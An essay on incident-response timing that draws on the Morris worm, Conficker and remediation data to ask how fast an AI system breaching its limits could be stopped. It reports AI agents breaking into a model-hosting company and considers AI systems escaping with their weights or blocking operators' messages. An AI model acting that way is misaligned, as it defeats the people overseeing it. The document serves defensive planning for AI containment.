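# How quickly institutions respond to fast-moving technical crises, and how long it would take to stop an AI system that breaches its limits

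## The stages of a response and how each is timed

Incident response means noticing that a computer system has failed or come under attack, stopping the damage, and repairing what was harmed. It now extends to breaching AI systems, which act outside the limits their operators set, whatever the cause. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the evidence on how long it would take to stop such a system comes from older crises that did not involve AI.

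A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer across a network, usually by exploiting a flaw in software that many of them run. A patch is a change to the software that closes the flaw, and each computer stays open to attack until someone installs it. A domain name is the readable address of a server, such as example.org, and whoever registers the name decides which machine it leads to. A credential is a password, key or token that lets a person or program use a system, and revocation means making it invalid so that systems refuse it.

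A trained AI model is a set of files full of numbers, called weights. It runs on specialised chips in data centres, which together are known as "compute". Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model, even without its developer's consent. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can run code, send messages or log in to other systems over many steps instead of only answering questions. It needs compute, credentials and a network connection, and cutting off any of these is one way to try to stop it.

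### From the first alert to the last machine

A response begins with an alert, such as monitoring software flagging an odd login or a customer phoning to say that a service is down. Most alerts are harmless, so someone has to recognise when one is not. Under the US government's standard guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), staff at this point compare what they have seen with criteria written beforehand, and formally declare an incident if it meets them. The time to notice runs from the start of the harmful activity until someone able to act recognises it as a crisis. It is still running if an analyst spots the problem at night but cannot wake anyone with authority.

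*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) put the median length of that interval at 14 days for the intrusions that Google's Mandiant investigators handled in 2025, and at 122 days for espionage. The organisation found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases and heard from outsiders in the rest. A failure that crashes machines is much easier to notice than these intruders, who were trying to hide.

The time to stop runs from recognition to containment, the point at which the harm no longer spreads or continues, even if nobody has repaired the damage already done. In that time, the organisation has to gather the people it needs, who may work for several firms on several continents. They have to diagnose the problem and find a remedy. Someone with authority has to decide to use it, and someone has to carry it out. In the best case, the remedy is a kill switch, a single action that stops a program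 wherever it runs. Otherwise it may be a rollback, which replaces a new version of the software with the previous one.

The last stage is the time to finish, when responders reach every affected system and check that they have missed none. It ends when someone has repaired the last system or shut down the last copy. It is easy to check too little, and Nelson and colleagues warn that after a superficial search an incident may continue indefinitely on machines nobody is watching.

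The Code Red worm of July 2001 illustrates why stopping and finishing should be timed separately. The worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight, and it did. But Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, describe how infected machines with wrongly set clocks kept it alive, and it broke out again on 1 August. They inferred from its slower spread the second time that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in the eleven days between.

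The steps do not always come in this order. Moore, Shannon and colleagues point out in *Internet Quarantine* that recognising a worm's traffic is far easier than understanding the flaw it exploits, let alone writing a patch, so responders can often contain a worm before they diagnose it. Sometimes they deliberately investigate first, letting an intruder carry on in a closed-off environment. Nelson and colleagues allow for this but want lawyers to discuss it beforehand, since the intruder may use the extra time to break into something else.

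### What a delay costs

Suppose the number of machines infected by a worm doubles every hour. In six hours it grows 64-fold (2⁶). If 100 machines are infected when a team starts working out whom to call, and that takes six hours, the team will then face 6,400 infected machines.

Code Red was faster than that. Staniford and colleagues described its growth with an equation from epidemiology:

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

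Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, *t* is time in hours, and *K* is the number of other machines each infected machine compromises per hour at the start. They estimated *K* at 1.8. At that rate, the number of infected machines would double every ln 2 / 1.8 hours, or about 23 minutes, and grow nearly 50,000-fold in six hours.

The worm cannot keep spreading at that rate for long because of the factor (1 − *a*). As the infected share rises, more attempts reach machines that already have the worm, and growth slows. Code Red infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours, which left few vulnerable machines to infect. An hour's delay therefore does far more harm early in an outbreak than late, and the early hours are when people are still arguing about whether there is a problem.

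Moore and colleagues simulated how quickly two defences would have to act against a worm like Code Red. They called a defence effective if it held the infection to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. Blocking the addresses of infected machines worked only if detecting each machine, telling everyone and activating the block took less than 20 minutes in total. Filtering out the worm's content worked if it took less than two hours. Content filtering allows more time because one description of the worm is enough to block all its copies, while defenders have to update a list of addresses for every newly infected machine. For a worm that probed a hundred times faster than Code Red, even content filtering had to start within about two minutes. These figures assume that every machine on the internet takes part in the defence and receives the information at once.

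Repair can be timed by its half-life, the time owners take to fix half of the remaining machines. If the half-life is ten days, the share left unfixed after *t* days is 2^(−t/10), which comes to 10% after about 33 days and 1% after about 66. Fixing the next 9% of machines therefore takes as long as fixing the first 90%. In 2005, the security company Qualys measured a half-life of 19 days for external systems and 48 for internal ones.

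Real repairs take longer than the formula predicts because the half-life isn't constant. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) tracks flaws that attackers are known to exploit, as listed by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and counts each flaw on each machine separately. In the year to October 2025, 68% were still open a week after listing, 35% after 28 days, 21% after 91 and 9% after 364. The half-life between day 7 and day 28 was about 22 days, and at that rate only 5% would have been open at day 91. In the second half of the year after listing, the half-life was more than 300 days. Qualys attributes the remaining open flaws to unclear ownership, old systems and restrictions on when staff may make changes. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracked vulnerable systems visible from the internet, found that for most flaws the decline was roughly linear but slowly levelled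 out. In both cases, extrapolating from the first few weeks would underestimate how long the last few machines take to fix.

An incomplete fix may be tolerable for many flaws. It is less tolerable when whatever remains can spread again, as the Code Red worm did. The same worry applies to an AI system if someone still holds a copy of its weights.

### Why one figure misleads

There are several credible estimates of how long organisations took to fix known-exploited flaws in 2025. Among flaws that were fixed, Qualys found a median of 9 days from detection and a mean of about 24. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives a median of 43 days for full resolution and reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws. After a year, 9% were still open. The 9-day figure is accurate, but it excludes unfixed flaws, which are the ones attackers can still exploit.

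Averages cause similar problems in running large online services. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations at Google to test the popular "mean time to recovery" and judged such statistics "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis". Some engineering teams track several time measurements instead. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* describes a dashboard that shows four of them.

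The time to notice a crisis, the time to stop it and the time to finish the repairs have different causes, and the total doesn't show which of them was long. Two crises can each take ten days for different reasons. In one, nobody notices for almost ten days, and then an engineer stops it within the hour. In the other, everyone notices at once, but repair crews spend ten days visiting machines. Better monitoring would greatly shorten the first crisis but not the second.

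### What machines can do in seconds

Software can do part of every step. The table sets out what it can do, and what more often determines the pace.

| Step | Counts towards | What software can do in seconds | What usually causes the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Time to notice | Scan records and flag anomalies | Nobody monitors that system |
| Recognition | Time to notice | Match events against set criteria | Judging whether the alarm is false |
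| Gathering people | Time to stop | Page whoever is on call | Nights, holidays, outside firms |
| Diagnosis | Time to stop | Combine records from many machines | Scarce specialist knowledge |
| Finding a remedy | Time to stop | Retrieve one prepared earlier | Writing and testing a new patch |
| Decision | Time to stop | Apply a rule approved beforehand | Authority, contracts, legal advice |
| Carrying it out | Time to stop | Isolate a machine, refuse a credential | Other parties control the system |
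| Reaching every system | Time to finish | Push an update automatically | Owners who must each act |
| Checking | Time to finish | Scan again for the flaw | Deciding that the search was thorough |

Law and contracts matter most at the decision stage. In many organisations, only senior leaders are allowed to shut down a critical service. Where an outside company runs the systems, Nelson and colleagues advise that the contract should state what that company may do on its customer's behalf, including whether it may switch off a service immediately to contain an incident. A cloud provider might be able to disconnect a customer in seconds but take hours to establish that it is allowed to.

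One answer is pre-authorisation, which gives named people or programs permission, before a crisis, to take a drastic step without asking. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting security software automatically quarantine malicious programs or isolate a compromised machine, and letting internet and cloud providers act automatically against certain kinds of attack. Somebody still has to make the decision, but can make it without the pressure of a crisis. The drawback is that false alarms will sometimes trigger the response. In Moore and colleagues' address-blocking scheme, for instance, a detection error would cut off a healthy machine.

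Without such preparation, human response times have been slow to improve. Moore and colleagues concluded that system administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours during Code Red. Qualys found that between 58% and 63% of known-exploited flaws were still open a week after detection in each of four successive years. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) relays Verizon's suggestion that this may be a "speed of light", a limit on how fast any process can go if it depends on human triage, approvals and scheduled maintenance. Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells automated repair, so the claim should be treated with some caution. The number of flaws to fix also grew nearly eightfold over those years, so the flat percentage may partly reflect teams that got faster but had more to fix. The technical difficulty of a fix is a poor guide to how long it takes. Changing a weak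 password takes a minute, yet Verizon found that it took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak-password and permission problems in third parties' cloud accounts.

Attackers need fewer approvals than defenders do. Criminals who break into a network often pass the access to a second group, and Kutscher reports that the median time for this handoff fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Staniford and colleagues argued in 2002 that a worm carrying a complete list of its targets could infect them all in tens of seconds, too fast for any response that involves a person. Only measures already in place can help against an attack that fast.

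### Why compare these five crises

A fast response must also come from organizations that are well placed to stop the spread. When Moore and colleagues dropped the assumption that everyone takes part, they found that the 40 largest internet providers, filtering within two hours, could hold a Code Red-like worm to under 5% of vulnerable machines. When thousands of companies filtered just as quickly instead, covering the customer networks in three quarters of the internet's component networks, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines.

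The Morris worm of 1988, Conficker from 2008, WannaCry in 2017, Log4Shell in 2021 and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 are worth comparing because they differ in who controlled the remedy and how many separate parties had to act before it worked. At one extreme a single party can end the harm alone, and at the other thousands of owners must each act. An AI system could fall anywhere in that range. A developer can switch off a system that runs only in its own data centre, but if outsiders have copied the weights, everyone who holds a copy has to be found and persuaded or compelled to stop using it.

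## Raising the alarm during the Morris worm of 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. The network then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities and research laboratories, and no one organisation ran it. Within 13 hours, researchers at Berkeley had published steps that could stop the worm, but clearing it from most sites took another day and a half, largely because the researchers had trouble telling people at other sites.

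### How it spread and why machines seized up

The worm infected Sun 3 and VAX computers that ran versions of the Unix operating system developed at Berkeley. It could get in through sendmail, the program that handled email, because many sites had left on a debugging feature that let outsiders send commands to the machine. A bug in finger, a service for looking up users, gave it the same access on VAXes. The worm also guessed passwords and exploited lists of "trusted" machines that could log in to each other without a password. Once inside, it used the machine's own compiler and linker, the tools that turn code into a working program, to build a new copy of itself.

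Morris had designed each copy of the worm to check for others on the same machine, so that one of them would quit. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford) explains that this failed because one copy in seven skipped the check, and copies due to quit kept working for a long time first. Machines therefore filled up with worms. *A Tour of the Worm* (Seeley, 1989) records that the worm reached the main computer science machine at the University of Utah at 11:49 p.m. Eastern time. 77 minutes later, the machine had reached its limit of 100 active processes and was unusable. An administrator killed the worms, but new ones overloaded the machine again within about 20 minutes.

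The worm destroyed no data, so this overload was most of the harm. It was also why people noticed the worm so quickly. Experts told the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, that a slightly different program could have stayed hidden for weeks (*Computer Security*, 1989).

### From release to clean-up

The worm was launched at 5:02 p.m. Eastern time, according to Cornell's mail logs, although some investigators thought it started from a machine at MIT. Stanford noticed it at about 9 p.m. At 10:04 p.m. it reached a gateway at Berkeley, where Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley soon spotted the unusual load. By 11:40 p.m. the Berkeley group had worked out two of the worm's routes and was shutting down network services.

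Others misread the same symptoms. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) describes how staff at the MIT Media Lab mistook the worm for a runaway program of their own, killed it and went out for dinner. They realised what it was only afterwards. Spafford, at Purdue University, at first blamed a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart.

At 2:28 a.m. on Thursday, Peter Yee of NASA, who was working with the Berkeley group, posted the first public warning to a mailing list for network specialists. The official chronology puts this post three hours earlier, probably because someone mistook Pacific time for Eastern. The astronomer Clifford Stoll estimated in the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) that the worm had infected roughly 1,000 machines by 4 a.m.

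Berkeley had interim steps ready by 5 a.m., and Keith Bostic sent them out at 5:54 a.m. The steps were to disable the debugging feature in sendmail and to rename the compiler and linker. Renaming was drastic, but Eichin and Rochlis judged it effective because the worm needed those tools to build new copies, however it got in.

The sendmail patch did not stop the worm by itself. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tried it on one machine at about 6:30 a.m., and the worm came back. Purdue found the same problem at 2:50 p.m. Spafford reports that people at several sites, including Berkeley and MIT, had known this for more than 12 hours without publicising it.

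At 9:20 p.m. on Thursday, Purdue staff confirmed a much simpler defence. The worm built its program under the filename "sh" in a temporary folder, so creating a directory called "sh" there first prevented it from creating the file. This took one command and didn't disrupt users. About an hour later, Bostic posted a repaired version of finger.

Teams at MIT and Berkeley spent the night translating the worm back into readable code, partly to find out whether it had damaged files or left something behind to go off later. MIT finished at 5 a.m. on Friday and Berkeley at 9 a.m., and they found nothing of the kind. By 6 p.m. on Friday the worm was gone from most sites.

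### How the warnings got stuck

Berkeley had to send its fixes over the network that the worm was attacking. Some recipients couldn't read their mail because their machines were overloaded. For this reason, Spafford couldn't read Bostic's message at 7:30 a.m. and got to it only at 8:18.

Many administrators then made things worse by turning off their email when they heard that the worm came in through sendmail. The worm kept spreading by its other routes, but the instructions for stopping it could no longer get in by email. Email also passed through intermediate machines, so a site that shut down its mail could cut off others further along. Eichin and Rochlis call these shutdowns a serious mistake. The Media Lab's own notice, posted at 3:10 a.m., illustrates the administrators' dilemma. The lab would refuse outside mail until someone found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it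 without using email".

The delays were long even between people who were working on the problem full-time:

| Message | Sent on Thursday | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Sudduth's anonymous warning | 3:34 a.m. | Reached MIT about 50 hours later |
| Bostic's first fixes | 5:54 a.m. | Reached Los Alamos National Laboratory 9 to 12 hours later |
| Edward Wang's explanation of the finger attack | 8:07 a.m. | A colleague at Berkeley left it unread for about 12 hours |
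| Spafford's forwarded warning | 8:18 a.m. | Reached the University of Maryland nearly 13 hours later |
| Purdue's explanation of the finger attack | About 6 p.m. | Never left Purdue, because of a mail error |
| Bostic's repaired finger program | 10:18 p.m. | Arrived corrupted; many sites had to wait until Friday |

The network didn't cause all of these. Wang's email only had to reach someone at the same university, who was presumably too busy fighting the worm to read it.

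Disconnecting completely was a more defensible choice than turning off mail. Eichin and Rochlis rate it as simple and very effective at keeping the worm out. But a disconnected site could not receive the fixes it needed to reconnect safely. Many sites instead left only one or two computers online to exchange messages and watch the worm. MIT and Berkeley, which did much of the analysis, never cut their outside connections.

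### Sudduth's anonymous warning

The best early advice came from Andrew Sudduth at Harvard, who had heard about the worm in a phone call from its author, Morris. Sudduth posted an anonymous message to the mailing list that Yee had used, warning that there might be a virus loose on the internet and adding, "I hope it is a hoax." He gave three steps for stopping it: fix or turn off finger, rebuild sendmail without the debugging feature, and turn off a service for running commands remotely.

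Seeley and Spafford give the same time for the message, though Seeley writes it as 12:34 a.m. Pacific time and Spafford as 3:34 a.m. Eastern. The routing record that Eichin and Rochlis reprint confirms it, with a first stamp of 3:34:46 a.m. Eastern on Thursday.

Accounts also disagree about how late Sudduth's message arrived. Eichin and Rochlis describe a 20-hour delay followed by a six-hour one, and the official chronology also gives 26 hours. According to the timestamps in the routing record, the delay was a day longer. The message got stuck at a relay machine that was offline for most of the crisis. It reached the mailing list's host 47 hours after Sudduth sent it, which fits Seeley's "almost two days", and reached MIT on Saturday morning, when the worm was largely gone.

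Prompt delivery of Sudduth's message would have helped a good deal, since nobody else described the finger attack publicly until Thursday evening, almost 16 hours after he did. The three steps would not have closed every route, because the worm could still spread through trusted logins. Administrators might also have ignored instructions from an obviously fake address, "foo@bar.arpa". On Saturday, Sudduth admitted writing the message and said he had sent it anonymously to avoid questions about the source of the information.

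### Who coordinated the response

GAO found that people who detected the worm did not know whom to tell, and that there was no plan for such an emergency. The Defense Communications Agency monitored Milnet, the military part of the network, but could not see the attack in its data because the worm's traffic looked like routine activity. It learned of the attack when people contacted it early on Thursday. At 11:30 a.m. that day it cut the mail links between Milnet and Arpanet, the research network, and it restored them at 11 a.m. on Friday.

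The people who stopped the worm mostly knew each other already. Stoll phoned the network operations centres at about 5 a.m. and the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, at 6:45. Spafford forwarded Bostic's fixes to more than 30 administrators, most of whom had not yet heard of the worm. That group grew into the "phage" mailing list, which eventually had over 300 members. When messages to the specialists' list got stuck, the quickest remedy was to phone Mark Lottor at SRI, the institute that hosted the list, and have him push the queue through by hand. Livermore handed memos to employees at its gates.

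It also helped that, by chance, an annual Unix workshop was starting at Berkeley that Thursday. About 40 leading administrators and programmers were in town for it, and some of them joined the effort. Unfortunately, the workshop also kept the attendees away from their own machines. Bostic spent much of the day answering calls from panicked administrators.

Relying on informal contacts worked badly for anyone who did not have them. Los Alamos had no Unix expert on site, received conflicting advice and could not tell which fix was reliable or who had written it. Even people with contacts had trouble proving who they were. When the MIT team phoned Berkeley at 5:45 a.m. on Friday to exchange code, they struggled to convince the person who answered that they were not the attacker.

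### Where the figure of 6,000 comes from

Accounts of the worm usually say it infected about 6,000 computers. On Thursday evening, two MIT officials told a Boston television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Reporters applied the 10% to the whole internet, which gave 6,000. *With Microscope and Tweezers*, written by members of the MIT team, calls the infection rate "a pure guess".

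Nobody officially counted the infected machines. GAO notes that other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines, and cites a Harvard researcher who surveyed users over the internet and estimated the total at between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford's figure of less than 5% also implies fewer than 3,000. But according to one Stanford report, the worm reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines, which would make 1,000 too low. The total was probably a few thousand, and 6,000 looks too high.

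### The founding of CERT

On 8 November the National Computer Security Center gathered the people who had fought the worm. They recommended a round-the-clock coordination centre, a team of specialists who could be called in quickly, and a way to check that a fix was genuine. They also wanted a bank of telephone lines playing recorded instructions, so that the next warning would not depend on the network under attack. The same precaution would make sense against an AI agent that could read or block its operator's messages.

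DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, moved quickly, announcing the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on 6 December, less than five weeks after the worm. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute on 14 November, and they agreed to start the team there. Spafford says a break-in on Milnet on 29 November prompted the team's creation. The break-in may have hurried the announcement, but GAO, like Claims Journal, dates the team to mid-November.

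CERT's headquarters, the CERT Coordination Center, began with five staff and over 100 outside specialists on call. DeHart (1989) describes its role as supplementing the informal network of experts, with a single point of contact available 24 hours a day. It was meant to help stop incidents sooner by reducing the time people spent working out whom to call and which fix to trust.

CERT could only make recommendations, so it could not force anyone to write or install a patch. More than a month after the worm, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied patches for the sendmail and finger flaws.

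### The three times

People at Berkeley discovered the worm about five hours after it was launched at Cornell. At many other sites, no one noticed it until Thursday morning.

The worm took about 44 hours to stop, if the end point is 6 p.m. on Friday, when most sites were clear. Berkeley took about eight of those hours to find and send out steps that worked. People spent the other 36 hours distributing fixes, discovering that the sendmail patch was not enough by itself, and cleaning machines.

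The full cleanup took at least a month. Monitoring equipment recorded infection attempts from surviving copies of the worm until early December, and almost a month after the attack some sites had reportedly still not reconnected their computers.

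## Bringing separate organisations together against Conficker, 2008 to 2010

Conficker was a worm that spread through Windows computers from November 2008. It joined them into a botnet, a set of infected machines that an outsider can control remotely. By then, specialists could analyse a new worm in days and email each other while they worked. But the remedy they chose needed help from the organisations that run the internet's domain names. More than a hundred of these organisations were eventually needed, and nobody had the authority to order them all to act.

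### How the worm looked for orders

Defenders had become good at shutting down the fixed addresses from which criminals controlled their botnets, so Conficker's author, who may have been a group, used addresses that changed daily. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) worked out the method in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*. Each infected machine fetched the date from a large website such as Google or Baidu and fed it into a formula that produced 250 meaningless domain names. All machines with the same variant of the worm got the same list. They tried every name and, if one led to a server, downloaded and ran the program there. The author could run the formula in advance, register a single name from a coming day's list and put new instructions there.

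Defenders could run the formula too, but they had to register or block every name, every day, for as long as infected machines existed. They also could not use the names to send a clean-up program, because the worm accepted only programs digitally signed by its author. Defenders would be in a similar position against an AI system that had escaped with its own weights and could rent compute from any willing provider, since they would need every provider to refuse it.

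The last part of a domain name, such as .com or .cn, is its top-level domain, and the organisation that runs it is a registry. Three variants of the worm set the scale of the task:

| Variant | Names per day | Top-level domains | Names each machine tried | How often | Starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 5 | All 250 | Every 3 hours | 26 November 2008 |
| B | 250 | 8 | All 250 | Every 2 hours | 1 January 2009 |
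| C | 50,000 | 110 | A random 500 | Once a day | 1 April 2009 |

The lists for A and B did not overlap, so defenders had to cover 500 names a day. Symantec described the jump to 50,000 a day as a direct response to the defenders' efforts.

The jump also made it harder for the author to reach infected machines. A machine with variant A or B would find any name the author registered, but a machine with variant C tried only 1% of the day's names. If the author held *k* of them, the chance of a given machine finding at least one that day was roughly 1 − 0.99^*k*. One name would reach 1% of the machines, and it would take 69 to reach half. Missing a single name was therefore far less dangerous for the defenders with C than with A or B, but C was hard to block because so many registries had to cooperate.

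Variant C could also receive instructions without using a domain name. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran's *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (2009) describes a peer-to-peer service through which infected machines found each other and passed on new code directly. Some defenders suspected that the 50,000 domain names were a decoy to keep them busy.

### From one man's purchases to a coalition

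Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw that Conficker later exploited on 23 October 2008, outside its monthly schedule, because attackers were already using the flaw. Conficker A appeared 29 days later, when many computers still lacked the patch. At 6 p.m. on 20 November, infected machines were probing the monitoring network of SRI International, a research institute, about 3,000 times an hour. By 9 a.m. the next day, the rate had reached 115,000 an hour. On 22 November, Microsoft urged everyone to install the patch.

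For the next two months, defenders cooperated informally. The security company F-Secure registered a few of the worm's domain names to count the machines that contacted them. Support Intelligence, a small firm run by Rick Wesson, registered 500 names a day, at first with its own money. Other companies began to contribute, but the effort still placed a "precarious burden on a single individual", according to Piscitello's chronology, *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010). Piscitello was a security specialist at ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the domain name system.

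A similar effort had recently failed. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye registered domain names to keep criminals from regaining control of Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. FireEye held them off for about two weeks but couldn't afford to continue, and the criminals took the botnet back.

On 28 January 2009, Support Intelligence asked ICANN for help with the fees. The same day, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks botnets, opened a mailing list for the defenders, initially with nine people. Six days later, representatives of ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI and the largest registries met in Atlanta. As with the Unix workshop in 1988, the timing was lucky, because a conference on threats to the domain name system had already brought many of them there. The registries for .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz volunteered to block the worm's domain names themselves, so nobody would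 have to buy them.

Microsoft announced what became the Conficker Working Group on 12 February, along with a $250,000 reward for information leading to the conviction of the worm's author. According to Microsoft's account, reprinted in CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response*, the group had secured by that day every domain name the worm would generate over the next ten days.

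The intervals between new variants and organised answers were as follows:

| Variant | Identified | Organised answer | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | All names secured by 12 February 2009 | 83 |
| B | 29 December 2008 | All names secured by 12 February 2009 | 45 |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | None to its new way of receiving updates | – |
| C | 4 March 2009 | Names blocked by 1 April; none to peer-to-peer updates | 28 |
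| E | 7 April 2009 | None; it removed itself on 3 May | – |

Some accounts date C to February, probably because Microsoft used that letter for the variant that SRI called B++.

The response time fell from 83 days to 28 partly because by March the group already existed and knew what to do. But the worm's author also gave the group a deadline it could meet, because variant C was coded to start looking up domain names only on 1 April. Variant A had waited only five days before it started. From 26 November until 12 February, the author could have sent orders to A's machines through any domain name that the volunteers had not bought. The defenders were lucky that so little happened in those eleven weeks. One early attempt to use the worm failed without any action by them. On 1 December, machines with variant A contacted a fixed address to download a file, but according to F-Secure's *What we’ve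 learned from 10 years of the Conficker mystery*, the file wasn't there.

### The race to reach the registries by 1 April

Understanding variant C took very little of the 28 days, as SRI published its first analysis by 8 March. Most of the work was reaching the national registries, which ICANN had never tried to coordinate in an emergency. Piscitello reports that some of ICANN's contact details were wrong and others led to people with no authority to act. ICANN staff sent each registry a list of the names it needed to block, and the group prepared a briefing that explained why.

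Some registries would not block domain names without a court order. Court orders are poorly suited to a threat whose list of names changes daily, and Piscitello points out that even one day's delay at court could hold up the response. A few others replied that blocking the names would break their countries' rules, and one accused ICANN of threatening it.

The group was also still fighting the older variants, and it made mistakes. The fullest account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. On 10 and 17 March, the volunteers failed to register names that machines with the older variants were about to look up. Conficker's author used the gaps to upgrade more machines to variant C, and nearly a million were upgraded in all. "We've lost the battle from a/b to c", one member wrote on 19 March. Many of the volunteers had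 other full-time jobs and worked on Conficker at night and at weekends, so they struggled to find time to check the lists twice. A few thought that two or three paid staff might have caught the errors.

Blocking names also risked harming legitimate websites, because the formula sometimes produced their addresses. One of the names due on 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines. Millions of infected machines might have overloaded its site by contacting it at once, so the airline pointed the address at the group's servers instead. The group had to investigate each case. It occasionally took down legitimate sites by mistake, but seems to have restored them all promptly.

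Accounts differ on how many registries cooperated. Microsoft says ICANN had secured the cooperation of all 110 top-level domains by 1 April. The Rendon Group says the "vast majority" cooperated, and Piscitello, who worked for ICANN, also records refusals, so Microsoft's claim is probably too strong. Still, the Rendon Group found that the defenders had blocked all of that day's domain names. Newspapers and television had warned for weeks of a catastrophe on 1 April, but none occurred.

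### Trust in place of authority

One member told the Rendon Group that "we all knew each other", and another guessed that 80% to 90% of the people involved had worked together against earlier threats. Newcomers could join if someone vouched for them, and about a dozen members made the main decisions by consensus. T.J. Campana of Microsoft led the group at first, and Rodney Joffe of the registry operator Neustar led it later. Neither could give orders. One member said "we couldn't force anyone to do anything", because people would have quit.

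This let a handful of acquaintances start work within days, without waiting for contracts or a mandate. It also left out people who could have helped. On 4 February, SRI published the analysis that everyone was using, when none of its researchers belonged to the group. One researcher who joined more than a month late explained that "nobody invited us". By late March the mailing list had at least 300 people on it, too many to make decisions, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it. The group had already split into smaller teams for tasks such as analysing the code and registering names.

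The blocked domain names pointed to "sinkholes", servers that record which infected machines contact them. These records were valuable because security companies could use them to sell clean-up services to the machines' owners. Many members were commercial rivals and did not want to give each other this data, so the group stored it at Georgia Tech, a university that all sides regarded as neutral.

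ICANN had a little formal power and used it quickly. It waived its fees for the worm's domain names, which nobody had asked it to do before, and its lawyers dealt with the contract terms that might have stopped registries such as .com from blocking names. It could do little more with the national registries than pass on information and ask for their help. ICANN later created a standing procedure through which registries under contract can get a contractual waiver in an emergency, even for steps they have already taken. This comes close to pre-authorisation, but it doesn't help when a registry is unwilling to act or national law forbids it from acting.

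China was among the fastest to help, although the defenders had expected its registry, which has close ties to the government, to be difficult. The registry agreed soon after a public holiday and shut down all the Conficker domain names under .cn. According to some analysts, it also took over names that already had owners, without investigating them first. Most countries could not have done that without protest.

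The US government did much less as an institution. One member described its role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", which is somewhat unfair, since the FBI attended the Atlanta meeting and federal money paid for SRI's research. The CERT Coordination Center, founded after the Morris worm, asked Neustar early on whether it could help. But the government's own response team, US-CERT, joined the mailing list only in mid-March, about six weeks after the list opened. Members complained that agencies took information and gave none back, but they disagreed about whether the government should have done more. Several thought American leadership would have politicised the effort and put other countries off.

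### Whether the group stopped the author

The Rendon Group reported that members of the Conficker Working Group saw keeping the author from controlling the botnet as their biggest success, and their inability to clean the infected machines as their biggest failure. Its evidence came mainly from interviews with 15 members, who had some reason to judge their own work generously and who also reviewed the draft. According to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the working group's documents, two members also helped to get the study funded.

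The group's main achievement was to cut off the several million machines that still had A or B. The Rendon Group found no sign that these machines received any orders after the errors in March. But blocking domain names could not stop the author from using the peer-to-peer service, which on 7 April he or she used to send variant E to machines that already had C. Variant E installed Waledac, a program that sends spam, and fake antivirus software that tricked people into paying for it. The Register (2009) reported that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, counted 200,652 addresses on the peer-to-peer network in 24 hours. The author, or someone renting the botnet, therefore used part of it for about four weeks.

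It is less clear why Conficker's author never tried anything bigger. The new variants of February and March were plainly attempts to get around the group, and blocking the names closed the easiest route to most of the botnet. But the peer-to-peer route to machines infected with Conficker C stayed open after May 2009, and the author sent nothing more through it. Members told the Rendon Group that a truly determined author would have found and exploited another gap in the blocking.

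A more likely explanation for the silence is that the worm had become too famous. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarises reporting by Mark Bowden, who wrote a book about Conficker. Bowden had obtained a 2015 article, published in a restricted US government journal, which argued that cybercriminals created the worm. Bowden thinks they were Ukrainians who wanted a platform for theft and dropped it because it had drawn so much attention that it was "too hot to use". This theory fits the behaviour of the first variant, which shut itself down on machines with a Ukrainian keyboard layout, perhaps to avoid breaking local law.

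Conficker's author probably gave up, partly because the group made the botnet harder and riskier to use. Publicity can deter a thief who fears arrest, but defenders could not count on it to deter an AI system that breaches its limits.

### The machines that stayed infected

About seven million systems were still infected in October 2009, which supports members' view that the cleanup was an "absolute failure". In 2011 Joffe said that even such good cooperation was "generally powerless to stop determined attacks", according to ITPro's *Conficker ‘fading from view’*.

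The worm was hard to remove because it switched off Windows updates and blocked the websites of antivirus companies. People who cleaned a computer often reinfected it from a USB stick. Many infected computers ran pirated copies of Windows, and their owners were less likely to install patches. Joffe complained that laws against running programs on a computer without its owner's permission had stopped defenders from releasing a cure.

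Police and courts have since taken on some of this work. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* records that in August 2023 the FBI deleted a program called Qakbot from victims' computers under a US court order. The Conficker volunteers could not take that step. In November 2026, police forces working together in Operation Endgame seized 235 servers and 257 domain names, and Shadowserver gave data about the victims to those who could help them. The foundation now also runs a permanent service that quarantines millions of malicious domain names.

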